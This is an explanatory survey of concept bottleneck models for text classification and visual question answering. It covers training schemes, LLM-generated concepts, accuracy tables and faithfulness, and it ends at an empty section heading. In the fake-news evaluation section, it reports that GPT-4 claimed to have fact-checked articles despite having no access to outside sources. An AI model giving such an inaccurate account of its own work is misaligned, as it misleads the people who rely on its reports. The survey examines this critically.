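# Visual question answering and text classification through named intermediate concepts: methods, accuracy and failures

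## How a model can answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that first estimates a short list of properties that people have names for, then computes its output using only those estimates. Given a restaurant review, such a model might estimate that the food was good, the room pleasant and the service bad, and turn those estimates into a star rating. Anyone who disputes the rating can check the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

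The idea is older than its name. Around 2009 computer-vision researchers built systems of this type to recognise faces and animals, and end-to-end models soon overtook them in accuracy. An end-to-end model is one that its developers train to go straight from input to answer, with no readable step required in between. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the older design with modern neural networks and wrote it as

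y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input (an X-ray, a review), g turns it into a list of concept values, and f turns those values into the answer y. A concept is a property with a human-readable name, such as "food quality" or "the plane is in the air", and the model estimates its value for each input. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) call g the concept predictor and f the label predictor in *Language in a Bottle*. The input affects y only through g(x), hence the name "bottleneck". Developers usually let g be as complicated as necessary and keep f simple, often a weighted sum, so that a person can follow the last step.

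### One review, worked by hand

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable so that one aspect of the meal changed and the others stayed the same. Other workers labelled the food, service, ambiance and noise in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and gave the whole text one to five stars. When the rewritten pairs were compared, changing the food from negative to positive raised the rating by an average of 1.84 stars, compared with 0.98 for service and 0.93 for ambiance.

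Those averages make a serviceable label predictor. Let +1 stand for positive, −1 for negative and 0 for unknown. Going from −1 to +1 is two units, so each weight is half the measured effect: 0.92 for food, 0.49 for service, 0.465 for ambiance. Start from 3 stars, the middle of the scale. (The starting point and the halving are conveniences; a working system fits its weights to training data.) The toy review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has good food, good ambiance and bad service, and no mention of noise, which the example leaves out:

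3 + 0.92 × (+1) + 0.465 × (+1) + 0.49 × (−1) = 3.895

That rounds to 4 stars. If the waiter is friendly, the sum rises to 4.875, which rounds to 5 stars. If instead the lobster is terrible, the sum falls to 2.055, which rounds to 2 stars. All three match the ratings that Abraham and colleagues give.

The sum gives the wrong rating when the review doesn't mention the service. It comes to 4.385, or 4 stars, where the toy example has 5. The error comes from scoring "unknown" as 0, exactly halfway between the scores for complaint and praise. In the measured averages, the rating rose by 0.91 stars between a complaint about service and no mention of it, but by only 0.53 between no mention and praise. Because the model has only three named inputs and three weights, a person can find a mistake like this by hand.

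The +1, 0 and −1 are hard values because each concept falls into one of a few categories. A soft score is a continuous number. Scoring a slow but polite waiter −0.3, for example, would raise the first sum to 4.238. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) uses hard values and a fitted weighted sum, much as above. Many other systems pass soft scores to f. These preserve shades of meaning that help accuracy, but they can also carry information that the concept's name does not cover, a problem known as leakage.

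### Training the two parts

Each training example for a concept bottleneck consists of an input x, its true concept values c and its true label y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training on these examples.

In independent training, g learns to predict c from x, and f separately learns to predict y from the true c. The two parts meet only at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect estimates. Sequential training starts with the same g but then fits f to g's estimates, so that f can adapt to the errors g tends to make. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over all the training examples,

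(error on the label) + λ × (error on the concepts)

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalises wrong concept values. With a large λ, g has to match the human annotations closely, and as λ approaches infinity the scheme behaves like sequential training. With a small λ, the values g produces for "bone spur" or "wing colour" can depart from what those names mean if that improves the final answer. At λ = 0, nothing ties the values to their names, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end model.

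Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. In the first, models graded the severity of knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 data points and ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, they identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The knee figures below are root mean square errors, in grade points, and the bird figures are the share of photographs the model misclassified.

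| Training | Knee X-rays (error in grade points) | Birds (wrong species) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Koh and colleagues call the bottlenecks comparable to the end-to-end models. That is fair or even modest for the knee data, where a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the end-to-end model trained on all of it. It is generous for the bird data, where the joint model trails by 2.4 percentage points and the other two by more than 6. The bottlenecks probably compare better on knees because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the list holds most of what the label depends on. The bird annotations were also cleaner than real ones would be. For example, if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, Koh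 and colleagues labelled every crow as having them.

The choice of scheme seems to matter more on text. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023) applied the three schemes to language models on restaurant and film reviews. Of the three, joint training predicted both labels and concepts best. They explain that the other two schemes freeze the language model once it has learned the concepts, whereas joint training keeps adjusting it to both targets. Ordinary end-to-end models still had the best label scores in most cases.

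### Changing a concept by hand

In an intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept value by hand and the model recomputes the answer. For example, a person who sees that the model has misjudged the service in the sum above can change the waiter's value from −1 to +1, which changes the rating. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird images, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes were corrected. Both experiments simulated interventions with corrections from the datasets' annotations, which were assumed to be correct, rather than from radiologists or birders.

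How much a correction helps depends on how f was trained. Independent training gave the lowest knee error once all ten values were correct, because f had been trained on true values, but it did slightly worse than the other two methods with no corrections. In a joint model with λ at 0.01, the concept values matched their names so poorly that replacing them with the true ones made the knee grades slightly worse.

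Soft scores also make it harder to correct a concept. In the sequential and joint bird models, f had learned from unbounded scores, and no particular number on that scale means "yes, the wing is black". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for yes and the 5th for no. Corrections worked better when they gave f probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, but the joint model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

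An intervention also changes only the model's estimate, so it can be useful even if the concept does not cause the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's value for swelling could still help it grade the arthritis more accurately.

### From pictures to texts and questions

Text classification means assigning a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative, or the topic of a news story. Predicting a star rating is the same task with a number as the label. The same formula applies, with the text as x, but the list of concepts is harder to obtain.

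Knees and birds were convenient choices because doctors and birdwatchers had already agreed on what to look for. A film review calls for concepts like acting and storyline, and a product review for build quality, but neither list helps detect fake news. Ludan and colleagues point out that experts have to draw up a new list for each task, and someone then has to annotate every training example with it. Tan and colleagues add that an annotator may need to read an entire text to label one concept. Because many things go unmentioned in a text, they allow a concept to be "unknown" as well as positive or negative. If a list omits something the label depends on, this limits how accurate any f can be. Much of the later work on text is an attempt to get concept labels without people. For example, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) have a small language model produce them without human labels or annotations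 from a large model.

Visual question answering means answering a question in ordinary language about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form, open-ended version of the task and released about 250,000 images with 760,000 questions. The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) defines the task more broadly, as giving any textual answer to a textual question about a visual input, including charts and documents. Because the answer can in principle be anything, many developers treat the task as classification over a long list of common answers, such as the 3,000 in an example from *Multimodal Intelligence* (2019).

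The input x is now an image and a question, and the useful concepts depend on both. *Dynamic Clue Bottlenecks* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a tennis player. The position of the hand and the ball helps answer "What shot is this player hitting?", while the court and the wet ground help answer "Is this inside or outside?" A developer can have g record a standard list of objects and attributes for every picture and let f pick out the ones relevant to the question. Fu and colleagues instead have g write a few short sentences for each question, such as "The nose of the plane is pointed up", and have f, a language model, rate how strongly those sentences support each possible answer.

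This differs from y = f(g(x)) in two ways. The label predictor receives the question as well as the concepts, because it needs the question to rate an answer. It also needs candidate answers, which in Fu and colleagues' experiments are the top answers from an end-to-end model that takes the image as input. The final choice between "landing" and "taking off" therefore depends on the written clues, but the clues don't determine which answers are on the shortlist.

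### Faithfulness, and what only looks like a bottleneck

An explanation is faithful if the model computed its decision from the things the explanation names. An explanation can persuade readers even if it has nothing to do with the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate faithfulness from an explanation's other merits and to measure it by degree, since a strict yes-or-no standard may be unattainable.

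In the plainest case, the model answers first, and then it or a second model writes an explanation. Fu and colleagues cite research in which models gave correct answers with wrong rationales. A more careful method trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect concepts in the internal activations of a finished end-to-end model. Koh and colleagues tried this on their bird dataset, and the probes got 9% of concept values wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a better probe could show only that information about a concept such as wing colour is present in the network. As *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) also stresses, concepts discovered this way need not contribute to the decision.

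Attention maps come from the model's own computation and show which words or image regions it weighted most heavily, but they don't show what it inferred from them. A map that highlights an aeroplane would look much the same whether the answer was "landing" or "taking off". The maps can also miss the relevant region. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining* (2018) reports that attention learned without supervision tends not to ground answers in a way people can interpret. For text, *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* makes the broader criticism that explanations from attention or gradients only approximate how the model decides.

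A free reasoning trace is the hardest to tell from a bottleneck, because the model writes out readable steps before it answers. But it can still use the whole image or review when it answers, and it need not follow the steps. Koh and colleagues call such a second route from input to answer a side channel. It makes interventions unreliable, since correcting a stated step may not change the answer. Some models described as concept bottlenecks also have a side channel. Yang and colleagues object to a design that adds a direct connection from the image features to the output to recover accuracy, which in effect averages a concept bottleneck with an end-to-end model.

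Closing the side channel requires withholding the original input from the classifier. In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) replaced each image with a caption and a short series of questions and answers, then classified the text alone. Performance on labelling the contents of images fell by about 5%. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) also classify text alone, using captions from a current multimodal model.

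Even then the guarantee covers only f. The concept predictor is usually an opaque neural network, and its values can be wrong, or right for the wrong reason. The final answer may not reveal such a problem. *Tell-and-Answer* (2018), an early question-answering system, wrote a caption and then answered from the caption and the question. It answered "yes" to two questions with the same high probability, although the caption mentioned the ferry asked about in one case and was irrelevant to the question in the other.

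## Text classification with concepts that a language model writes and scores

The Text Bottleneck Model (TBM) of Ludan and colleagues uses GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, to spare people the work of listing concepts and annotating texts with them. GPT-4 reads labelled examples and proposes concepts, then scores every text on them. A linear model fitted to those scores predicts the label. People supply only the labelled texts and a description of the dataset.

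### Building the list

GPT-4 writes each concept as a record with six parts. The prompt includes a few examples, such as this one for product reviews, shortened and paraphrased:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Build quality |
| Description | The craftsmanship, durability and overall construction of a product |
| Question | How well made is the product, according to the review? |
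| Possible responses | One of four: positive, negative, uncertain or not applicable |
| Response guide | Words like "sturdy" or "durable" count as positive, and "flimsy" or "easily broken" as negative. Vague or mixed remarks are uncertain, and silence on the matter is not applicable |
| Response mapping | +1 for positive, −1 for negative, 0 for the other two |

The question and the response guide matter most, because a bare name like "build quality" is too open to interpretation. The mapping gives a 0 both to a review that praises the materials but criticises the design and to a review that mentions neither, so the linear model can't distinguish them. Scoring an unmentioned concept as 0 can also distort the result, as it did for the restaurant review that left out the service.

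The list starts empty and grows by at most one concept per round. In each round, the program looks for texts that the current concepts fail to separate. Suppose the list holds only atmosphere and food quality. One reviewer liked both but complained of "quite limited choices on the menu" and gave 3 stars. Another praised the food, the atmosphere and the variety of choices, and gave 5. Both reviews score +1 on both concepts, so any label predictor has to give them the same rating. The best compromise is 4 stars, one star off for each. Given both reviews in its prompt, GPT-4 can propose "Menu Variety", on which the first scores −1 and the second +1. Giving the new concept a weight of 1 then produces 4 − 1 = 3 stars and 4 + 1 = 5 stars.

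To find such cases, the program takes the ten nearest neighbours of each training text, measured by their concept scores, and averages the errors in that neighbourhood. It puts up to 20 texts with the worst averages into the prompt. In the first round, when there are no scores yet, it picks texts at random. The prompt also lists the concepts the program has already accepted or rejected, to discourage GPT-4 from proposing them again.

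A second prompt asks GPT-4 to check its draft concept for responses that overlap or leave cases out, and for a leading question. For example, "Is the product expensive?" becomes a question about how the reviewer describes the cost. GPT-4 then scores the training texts on the revised concept, and the program refits the linear model. The program keeps the concept only if performance on 100 randomly chosen training texts improves by more than a set threshold. Ludan and colleagues ran 30 rounds on each dataset, so no list has more than 30 concepts.

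Any concept that helps predict the label does well on this test. "Overall quality of the restaurant" would pass easily, but it wouldn't help anyone understand why a restaurant got 2 stars.

### Scoring a text

GPT-4 scores the concepts zero-shot, without labelled examples of the concept it is scoring. It extracts short snippets from the text for each possible response, then weighs them against the response guide and picks an answer. In the prompt's example, a review mentions "nice sturdy packaging" and some printing flaws. The build quality is low because the packaging is not the product and only the flaws count. If the program can't parse GPT-4's output, it records a 0.

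For tasks with a numerical label, the last step is linear regression, a fitted weighted sum like the one for the restaurant ratings. For tasks with categories, it is logistic regression, which turns weighted sums into a probability for each class. The weights show how much each concept counts across the whole dataset, while the scores and snippets show how the method handled a single text. The label predictor uses the scores. The snippets are weaker evidence, because GPT-4 writes them before giving its answer and the answer may not depend on them.

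### Accuracy on twelve datasets

Ludan and colleagues tested TBM on 12 datasets, usually with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing, because every score costs money. Six datasets concern sentiment or tone, and the other six range from patents to fake news. The strongest end-to-end comparison is GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on the same examples. They also prompted GPT-4 to classify the texts directly, given up to ten labelled examples.

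The table shows accuracy on the nine datasets whose labels are categories. The last column is the accuracy of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 minus that of TBM, in percentage points, so a negative number means that TBM did better.

| Dataset | TBM | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Prompted GPT-4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.912 | 0.0 |
| Amazon product reviews | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.980 | −0.8 |
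| Sentiment of lines of poetry | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.628 | 2.0 |
| SNLI (relation between two sentences) | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.0 |
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 0.860 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 4.4 |
| Patents (technical field) | 0.464 | 0.604 | 0.474 | 14.0 |
| SciCite (purpose of a citation) | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.688 | 4.0 |
| Fake news | 0.755 | 0.950 | 0.842 | 19.5 |
| Partisan news | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.808 | 4.8 |

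On the three sentiment datasets, TBM averages 0.896 and GPT-3.5 averages 0.900, which is effectively a tie because a difference of a point or two on 250 texts is within sampling error. On the other six datasets, TBM averages 0.745 and GPT-3.5 averages 0.823. TBM scores far higher than naive Bayes, a simple word-count classifier that people can also inspect, which averages 0.643 on the sentiment datasets and 0.494 on the others.

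The design suits sentiment classification because a review's rating is roughly the sum of separate opinions, and GPT-4 can judge the food without knowing about the service. Ludan and colleagues suspect that the labels in the harder tasks aren't sums of this kind. For example, whether a news claim is accurate may depend on when someone made it, and a weighted sum has no term for the combination of claim and date.

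The comparison with prompted GPT-4 is informative because GPT-4 also scores the concepts. On fake news, GPT-4 classifies 84.2% of the articles correctly when prompted directly. Accuracy falls to 75.5% when GPT-4 scores the concepts and a linear model trained on the labels classifies the articles from those scores. The concept scores evidently leave out information in the articles that GPT-4 can use. On patents, the two methods are almost level, and only the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 does much better. Their shortfall against GPT-3.5 may be due more to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge of the patent categories than to the bottleneck.

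On some tasks, TBM also scores lower than models far smaller than GPT-4. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 0.904 on AG News after fine-tuning, compared with 0.860 for TBM.

For the three datasets with numerical labels, Ludan and colleagues report the mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and true values), where lower is better.

| Dataset | TBM | Best other model | Difference | TBM's error is higher by |
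|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB restaurant reviews | 0.367 | 0.272 (prompted GPT-4) | 0.095 | 35% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.467 | 0.400 (fine-tuned GPT-3.5) | 0.067 | 17% |
| Hate speech score | 1.179 | 1.079 (fine-tuned GPT-3.5) | 0.100 | 9% |

Ludan and colleagues report an average gap of 8.7% on these datasets, but they seem to have read an absolute difference in squared error as a relative one. The three absolute differences average 0.087, while the relative gaps average about 20%. The loss is still modest when measured in stars. On the CEBaB reviews, TBM's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is about 0.61 stars, compared with 0.52 for prompted GPT-4.

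### The quality of the concepts

Ludan and colleagues also had people check the quality of the concepts. In the first evaluation, three of the authors judged the concepts for six datasets by majority vote. They found that 25% of the concepts repeated an earlier one and 15% leaked the label, meaning that scoring the concept amounts to doing the task itself. Another 9% were harder to judge than the label, 6% were subjective, and 1% had nothing to do with the task. The concepts for poetry were much worse than the rest. An outside panel might have been harsher, since the authors were grading their own system.

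The fake-news prompt they print shows how the repetition arises. The accepted list already held "Misleading Information", "Misleading Language", "Non-credible Sources", "Unverified Sources" and "Exaggerated Claims in News Title", and the rejected list included "Misleading Headlines". GPT-4 next proposed "Misleading Information in the Title". Several of these concepts also nearly restate the label. If a model classifies an article as fake because it contains misleading information, the reader still doesn't know what was wrong with it.

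Concepts that leak the label may also account for part of TBM's accuracy. When Ludan and colleagues built the CEBaB model five times from the same starting conditions, the squared errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two best models both had leaking concepts, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". The other three did clearly worse than DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned language model with an error of 0.346. Five runs are too few to be conclusive, but they make the near parity on reviews look less secure than it does from the averages. Adding the concept "Customer Recommendation" sharply cut the error on Yelp reviews, but this may also reflect leakage, because whether a customer recommends a restaurant is very nearly the same information as the star rating.

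Most of the five runs produced concepts for food, service, ambiance, menu variety and the reviewer's expectations, and these concepts had large weights. The search was less reliable with only 50 training texts. In three such runs, test performance improved up to about five concepts and then declined as the program added overly specific ones, such as "Menu Misrepresentation".

### The accuracy of the scores

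In the second evaluation, students in a graduate AI course and GPT-4 answered the same concept questions about restaurant reviews and news articles. For each concept, Ludan and colleagues computed the correlation between the students' scores and GPT-4's (1 means they rise and fall together, 0 means they are unrelated) and the share of identical answers.

| Median over concepts | Restaurant reviews | Fake news |
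|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human scores | 0.814 | 0.317 |
| Identical answers | 0.893 | 0.549 |

The restaurant scores are good, especially since GPT-4 had no training examples for any of these concepts. For fake news, the agreement is too low for readers to rely on the reasons given for a decision.

Much of the trouble comes from concepts like "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 wrote that it had checked an article even though it had no access to outside sources. One article in the dataset reports that Wells Fargo's third-quarter profit rose 2% to $6 billion, and another that Toshiba's American nuclear unit has filed for bankruptcy. Both read like routine business news, but the first is labeled "fake" and the second "real". Checking the profit figure requires an outside source such as the bank's accounts. A model that has only the text can rely on what it learned in training or guess from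 the style, so its "Fact Checking" score doesn't show that the facts were checked.

The students could not check the facts from the questions any better than GPT-4 could. The low correlation therefore shows that readers can't get a stable value for the concept from the text, not that GPT-4 was wrong and the students right. For a bottleneck, this is just as bad as wrong scores from GPT-4. Intervention doesn't help either if the person making the correction can't tell what the correct value is.

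### A bias that the concept names revealed

Each example in SNLI consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. TBM's concepts for this dataset included "Hypothesis Truthfulness" and "Premise Verification", which appear to describe only one sentence each. Such concepts should be of little help, because the label describes a relation between the two sentences.

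Other researchers had found that models can often predict the label in such datasets from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the sentences left patterns in them. Ludan and colleagues think that TBM learned this bias. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored the same 0.864 and may have used the same patterns, but it has no list of concepts that would reveal this.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because GPT-4 received both sentences when it scored "Hypothesis Truthfulness" and may have based the score partly on the premise, despite the concept's name. A developer could test this by hiding the premise and checking whether the scores change.

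### What a call per concept costs

In TBM, the number of calls to the language model grows with the number of concepts. Scoring 30 candidate concepts on 250 training texts takes 7,500 judgements, and a finished model with 30 concepts needs 30 more for every new text. Ludan and colleagues put several texts into one prompt, which reduces the number of calls but not the number of judgements.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimates that classifying a million short film-review texts from the SST-2 dataset costs about $5 to $8 with small fine-tuned models and $192 to $327 with zero-shot prompting of a large model. If scoring one concept costs as much as one zero-shot classification, a 30-concept bottleneck would cost roughly $5,800 to $9,800 per million texts. The true cost is probably higher, because TBM's prompts include a response guide and GPT-4 must write out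 snippets and reasoning. Ludan and colleagues suggest training a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's scores.

A simpler way to reduce the number of model calls is to score all the concepts at once. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores ten yes-or-no concepts for each text in one call, which is as many calls as it would need to choose the label directly.

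TBM adds concepts one at a time and never revises earlier ones, whereas Butler and colleagues revise the whole list for up to 15 rounds. They give Haiku the classification errors, the change in accuracy when each concept is left out, and how often each concept applies to each class. Haiku keeps the most useful concepts and replaces the others. They keep the new list only if it does better in cross-validation, which tests the model on parts of the training data that it wasn't fitted to. In an emotion-labelling task, for example, Haiku replaced "Presence of exclamation marks" with a concept about concrete threats, which identifies anger more precisely. Most of the improvement came in the first few revisions. The search took about 5,000 calls per task.

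| Accuracy (%) | First list of ten | Revised list | Haiku choosing the label directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions (seven emotions) | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Butler and colleagues did not fine-tune a language model for comparison, so these figures don't strictly measure an accuracy gap. The right-hand column comes from a model that had no training examples, whereas the concept models learned from 400. This difference matters most for HELOC, where the texts are credit reports written out as sentences. Haiku labelled 77% to 85% of the applicants as risks, although the two classes are balanced, and did no better than chance. The revised concepts included numerical thresholds, such as at least one account more than 60 days insolvent. Training labels show where to set such thresholds, which Haiku could not learn from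 a single prompt. On AG News, where the category names are self-explanatory, using ten concepts lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, and revising them didn't help.

### Searching with more of the data

The texts shown to the language model also limit the concepts it can propose. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, point out that a prompt has room for only a few misclassified examples, so loops like TBM's tend to produce concepts far from the best available.

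In BC-LLM, a language model first reduces every text to key phrases. An ordinary statistical model then identifies which phrases predict the label, so that the language model can propose concepts based on many texts at once. The number of concepts is fixed in advance, often at about five. The program drops one concept at a time and tests a possible replacement, going through the whole list about five times. This requires far fewer concept scores than methods that start with hundreds or thousands of candidate concepts do.

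To decide whether to accept a replacement, the program splits the training data at random. The language model proposes a concept using one part, and the other part tests it. The probability of accepting the proposal is

min(1, P(held-out labels given the new list) / P(held-out labels given the old list))

where both probabilities also take into account the labels in the first part. If the held-out labels are more probable with the new concept, the program always accepts it. If they are half as probable, it accepts the concept half the time. Occasional steps backwards keep the search from getting stuck on the first reasonable list, and because the run produces many lists, the final prediction can average over them. The spread among the lists also indicates how certain the choice of concepts is. The price is that a user has several lists to read instead of one.

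Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the search settles on the K concepts that best predict the label, even if the language model often proposes poor ones. The proof concerns only prediction, although they describe these concepts as the correct ones. A concept that restates the label, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality", would be an excellent choice by that standard, so better statistics alone do not keep such concepts out.

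### Replacing the calls with similarity scores

Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, classify texts only by how similar they are to written concepts. They report that their method surpasses earlier concept bottlenecks with as few as ten training samples and performs comparably to large language models. An unofficial summary by Papernotes, published under the same title, describes the steps and gives the scores. It calls the method StructCBM and describes the ten samples as ten per class.

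DeepSeek-V3, a language model, writes two sets of concepts while the developers build the system. Prototype concepts describe what the texts of one class have in common, and discriminative concepts describe what one class has that another particular class lacks. DeepSeek also checks the concepts against the samples, and the program discards concepts that don't fit.

DeepSeek has no part in classifying new texts. A much smaller model turns the text and each concept description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program measures how closely the embeddings align. It first picks the few classes whose prototype concepts are most similar to the text. For each pair of these classes it then compares the discriminative concepts, and combines the results:

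final score = α × (prototype score) + (1 − α) × (discriminative score)

Suppose a story about a chipmaker's quarterly results gets a prototype score of 0.50 for business and 0.52 for science and technology. Its closest match among the concepts that distinguish business from technology scores 0.10 higher than its closest match among the concepts that distinguish technology from business, so the discriminative score is +0.10 for business and −0.10 for technology. With α at 0.75, the value used in the experiments that add the parts one by one, business scores 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.400 and technology scores 0.75 × 0.52 − 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.365. The discriminative concepts therefore put business ahead, although technology had the higher prototype score.

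Each concept belongs to a class from the start, so the method has no weights to fit and needs few examples. Papernotes reports the following accuracies with ten examples. The last column gives DeepSeek's accuracy when it classifies the texts directly, with examples in its prompt.

| Dataset | StructCBM | Best earlier concept bottleneck | Prompted DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 0.839 | 0.633 | 0.963 |
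| AG News | 0.855 | 0.683 | 0.790 |
| MedAbs (medical abstracts) | 0.607 | 0.378 | 0.637 |
| FinaQuery (financial queries) | 0.774 | 0.506 | 0.836 |

"Comparable to large language models" accurately describes StructCBM's results on medical abstracts, where it trails by 3 points, and understates its results on AG News. It doesn't fit SST-2, where the gap is more than 12 points. A likely reason is that similarity is a crude test of whether a text has a property. "The acting is far from good" and "the acting is good" express opposite opinions, but they share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings can be close together. A language model asked about the acting should easily tell them apart.

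StructCBM's concepts also explain less than TBM's. TBM's "food quality" can count for or against a restaurant, and a person can check its value without knowing the rating. A StructCBM prototype concept for sports news is part of a description of sports news, so a reader learns little more from a high score than that the text resembles that description. The final training step makes the concepts explain even less, because it adjusts the embedding model to move texts closer to the concepts of their own class, whether or not the wording of each concept applies to them. This step adds between 0.7 and 5.7 points, depending on the dataset.

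### Fifty questions about each patient

Most of these experiments use no more than a few hundred texts. In *ClinStructor*, K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025) used about 10,000 hospital admission notes to try to predict which intensive care patients would die. They criticise TBM because it repeats its search many times and because Ludan and colleagues tested it only on small datasets. Their method finds all its concepts in a single pass.

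A large language model reads 1,000 of the notes, half of them about patients who died, and for each note writes 20 questions that might help with the prediction. It also gives each question a short name and an importance score between 0 and 1. To merge duplicates among the 20,000 questions, the program groups those with the same wording or the same name, then adds up the importance scores in each group. It keeps one question from each of the 50 groups with the highest totals. Most of these are questions a doctor would ask first, such as the patient's age, current medication and vital signs.

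The large model then answers all 50 questions for each note, with "N/A" where the note has no answer. Asking each question separately would have taken more than 500,000 calls. K and colleagues then fine-tune smaller language models to predict death or survival from the 50 questions and answers alone. For comparison, they fine-tune the same models on the full notes.

They measure performance by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

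| Model that writes and answers the questions | Best result from the answers | Best result from the full notes |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.860 | 0.889 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.869 | 0.882 |

The loss is 2.9 points of AUC in one case and 1.3 in the other, and about 4 points with the smallest fine-tuned models. These figures may understate how much information the questions discard, because the answers come from a model with 32 or 70 billion parameters, while the small models process the full notes without that help. A large model fine-tuned on the notes would be a stricter comparison.

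Fewer questions might work almost as well. With LLaMA, the first 10 questions gave an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.854 for all 50. With Qwen, the AUC was only 0.741 with 10 questions but rose to 0.849 with 20. Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A".

ClinStructor loses less accuracy than TBM did on patents or fake news, but it is also a less readable bottleneck. Its concept values are free text, so the answer to "What is the patient's primary diagnosis?" can contain almost anything in the note. Its label predictor is a language model instead of a weighted sum, and K and colleagues acknowledge that a user can see which answers went into a prediction but not how each one affected it. If a hospital deletes a question about a patient's social habits, the model no longer receives that answer, but related details may still appear in other answers.

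To make the last step readable as well, K and colleagues propose using a separate small network for each question and adding the outputs. They also mention allowing only numbers or categories as answers, so that a simple model can do this step. They expect this to require many more questions and perhaps to reduce accuracy somewhat, since a simple model lacks the medical knowledge that a language model applies to the answers.

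## Text classification with concepts trained into the network

TBM has to send every new text to GPT-4, its concept predictor. A developer can avoid this by training a smaller language model to estimate the concepts. Training still requires concept labels, but afterwards the model needs only one pass over each new text, however many concepts there are.

Tan and colleagues built an early version of such a network. A language model such as BERT turns a text x into z, a vector of several hundred numbers that have no individual meaning. A small added layer turns z into concept values c, and the last layer computes the label y from c alone:

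x → z → c → y

In y = f(g(x)), the concept predictor g covers the first two arrows and the label predictor f covers the third. Koh and colleagues resized a layer inside an image network to match the number of concepts. Tan and colleagues instead add a new layer to a language model, because shrinking one of its existing layers to a handful of numbers would damage its representation of the text.

### Human labels extended by ChatGPT

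Tan and colleagues took their restaurant reviews from CEBaB and their film reviews from IMDB. People had labelled the film reviews for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. Having only these four concepts probably helps explain the accuracy gap, since a reviewer may like a film for another reason. Their method, C3M, uses ChatGPT to add concepts and to label more texts.

ChatGPT receives the human concepts and suggests others that matter in judging a film, such as the soundtrack. The program discards suggestions that rarely come up. ChatGPT then labels each missing concept "positive", "negative" or "unknown", using a prompt that includes one human-labelled example of each answer. Some of these labels will be wrong, and a model trained on them as if they were human labels would learn ChatGPT's mistakes.

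C3M therefore trains on blends of two reviews, a technique called mixup. It can't average two texts word by word, so it averages their vectors, along with their concept labels and their final labels:

z = λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂

c = λc₁ + (1 − λ)c₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The weight λ is random but always at least 0.5, so the first review counts at least as much as the second. If a person labelled the food as positive in a 5-star review, ChatGPT labelled it as negative in a 1-star review, and the two are blended in that order with λ at 0.8, the model is trained to predict 80% positive and 20% negative for the food, and 80% 5 stars and 20% 1 star for the rating. If ChatGPT misread the second review, its error makes up only a fifth of the food target. The error has a larger share when the review ChatGPT labelled comes first, so mixup reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

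### Similarity scores corrected with the class label

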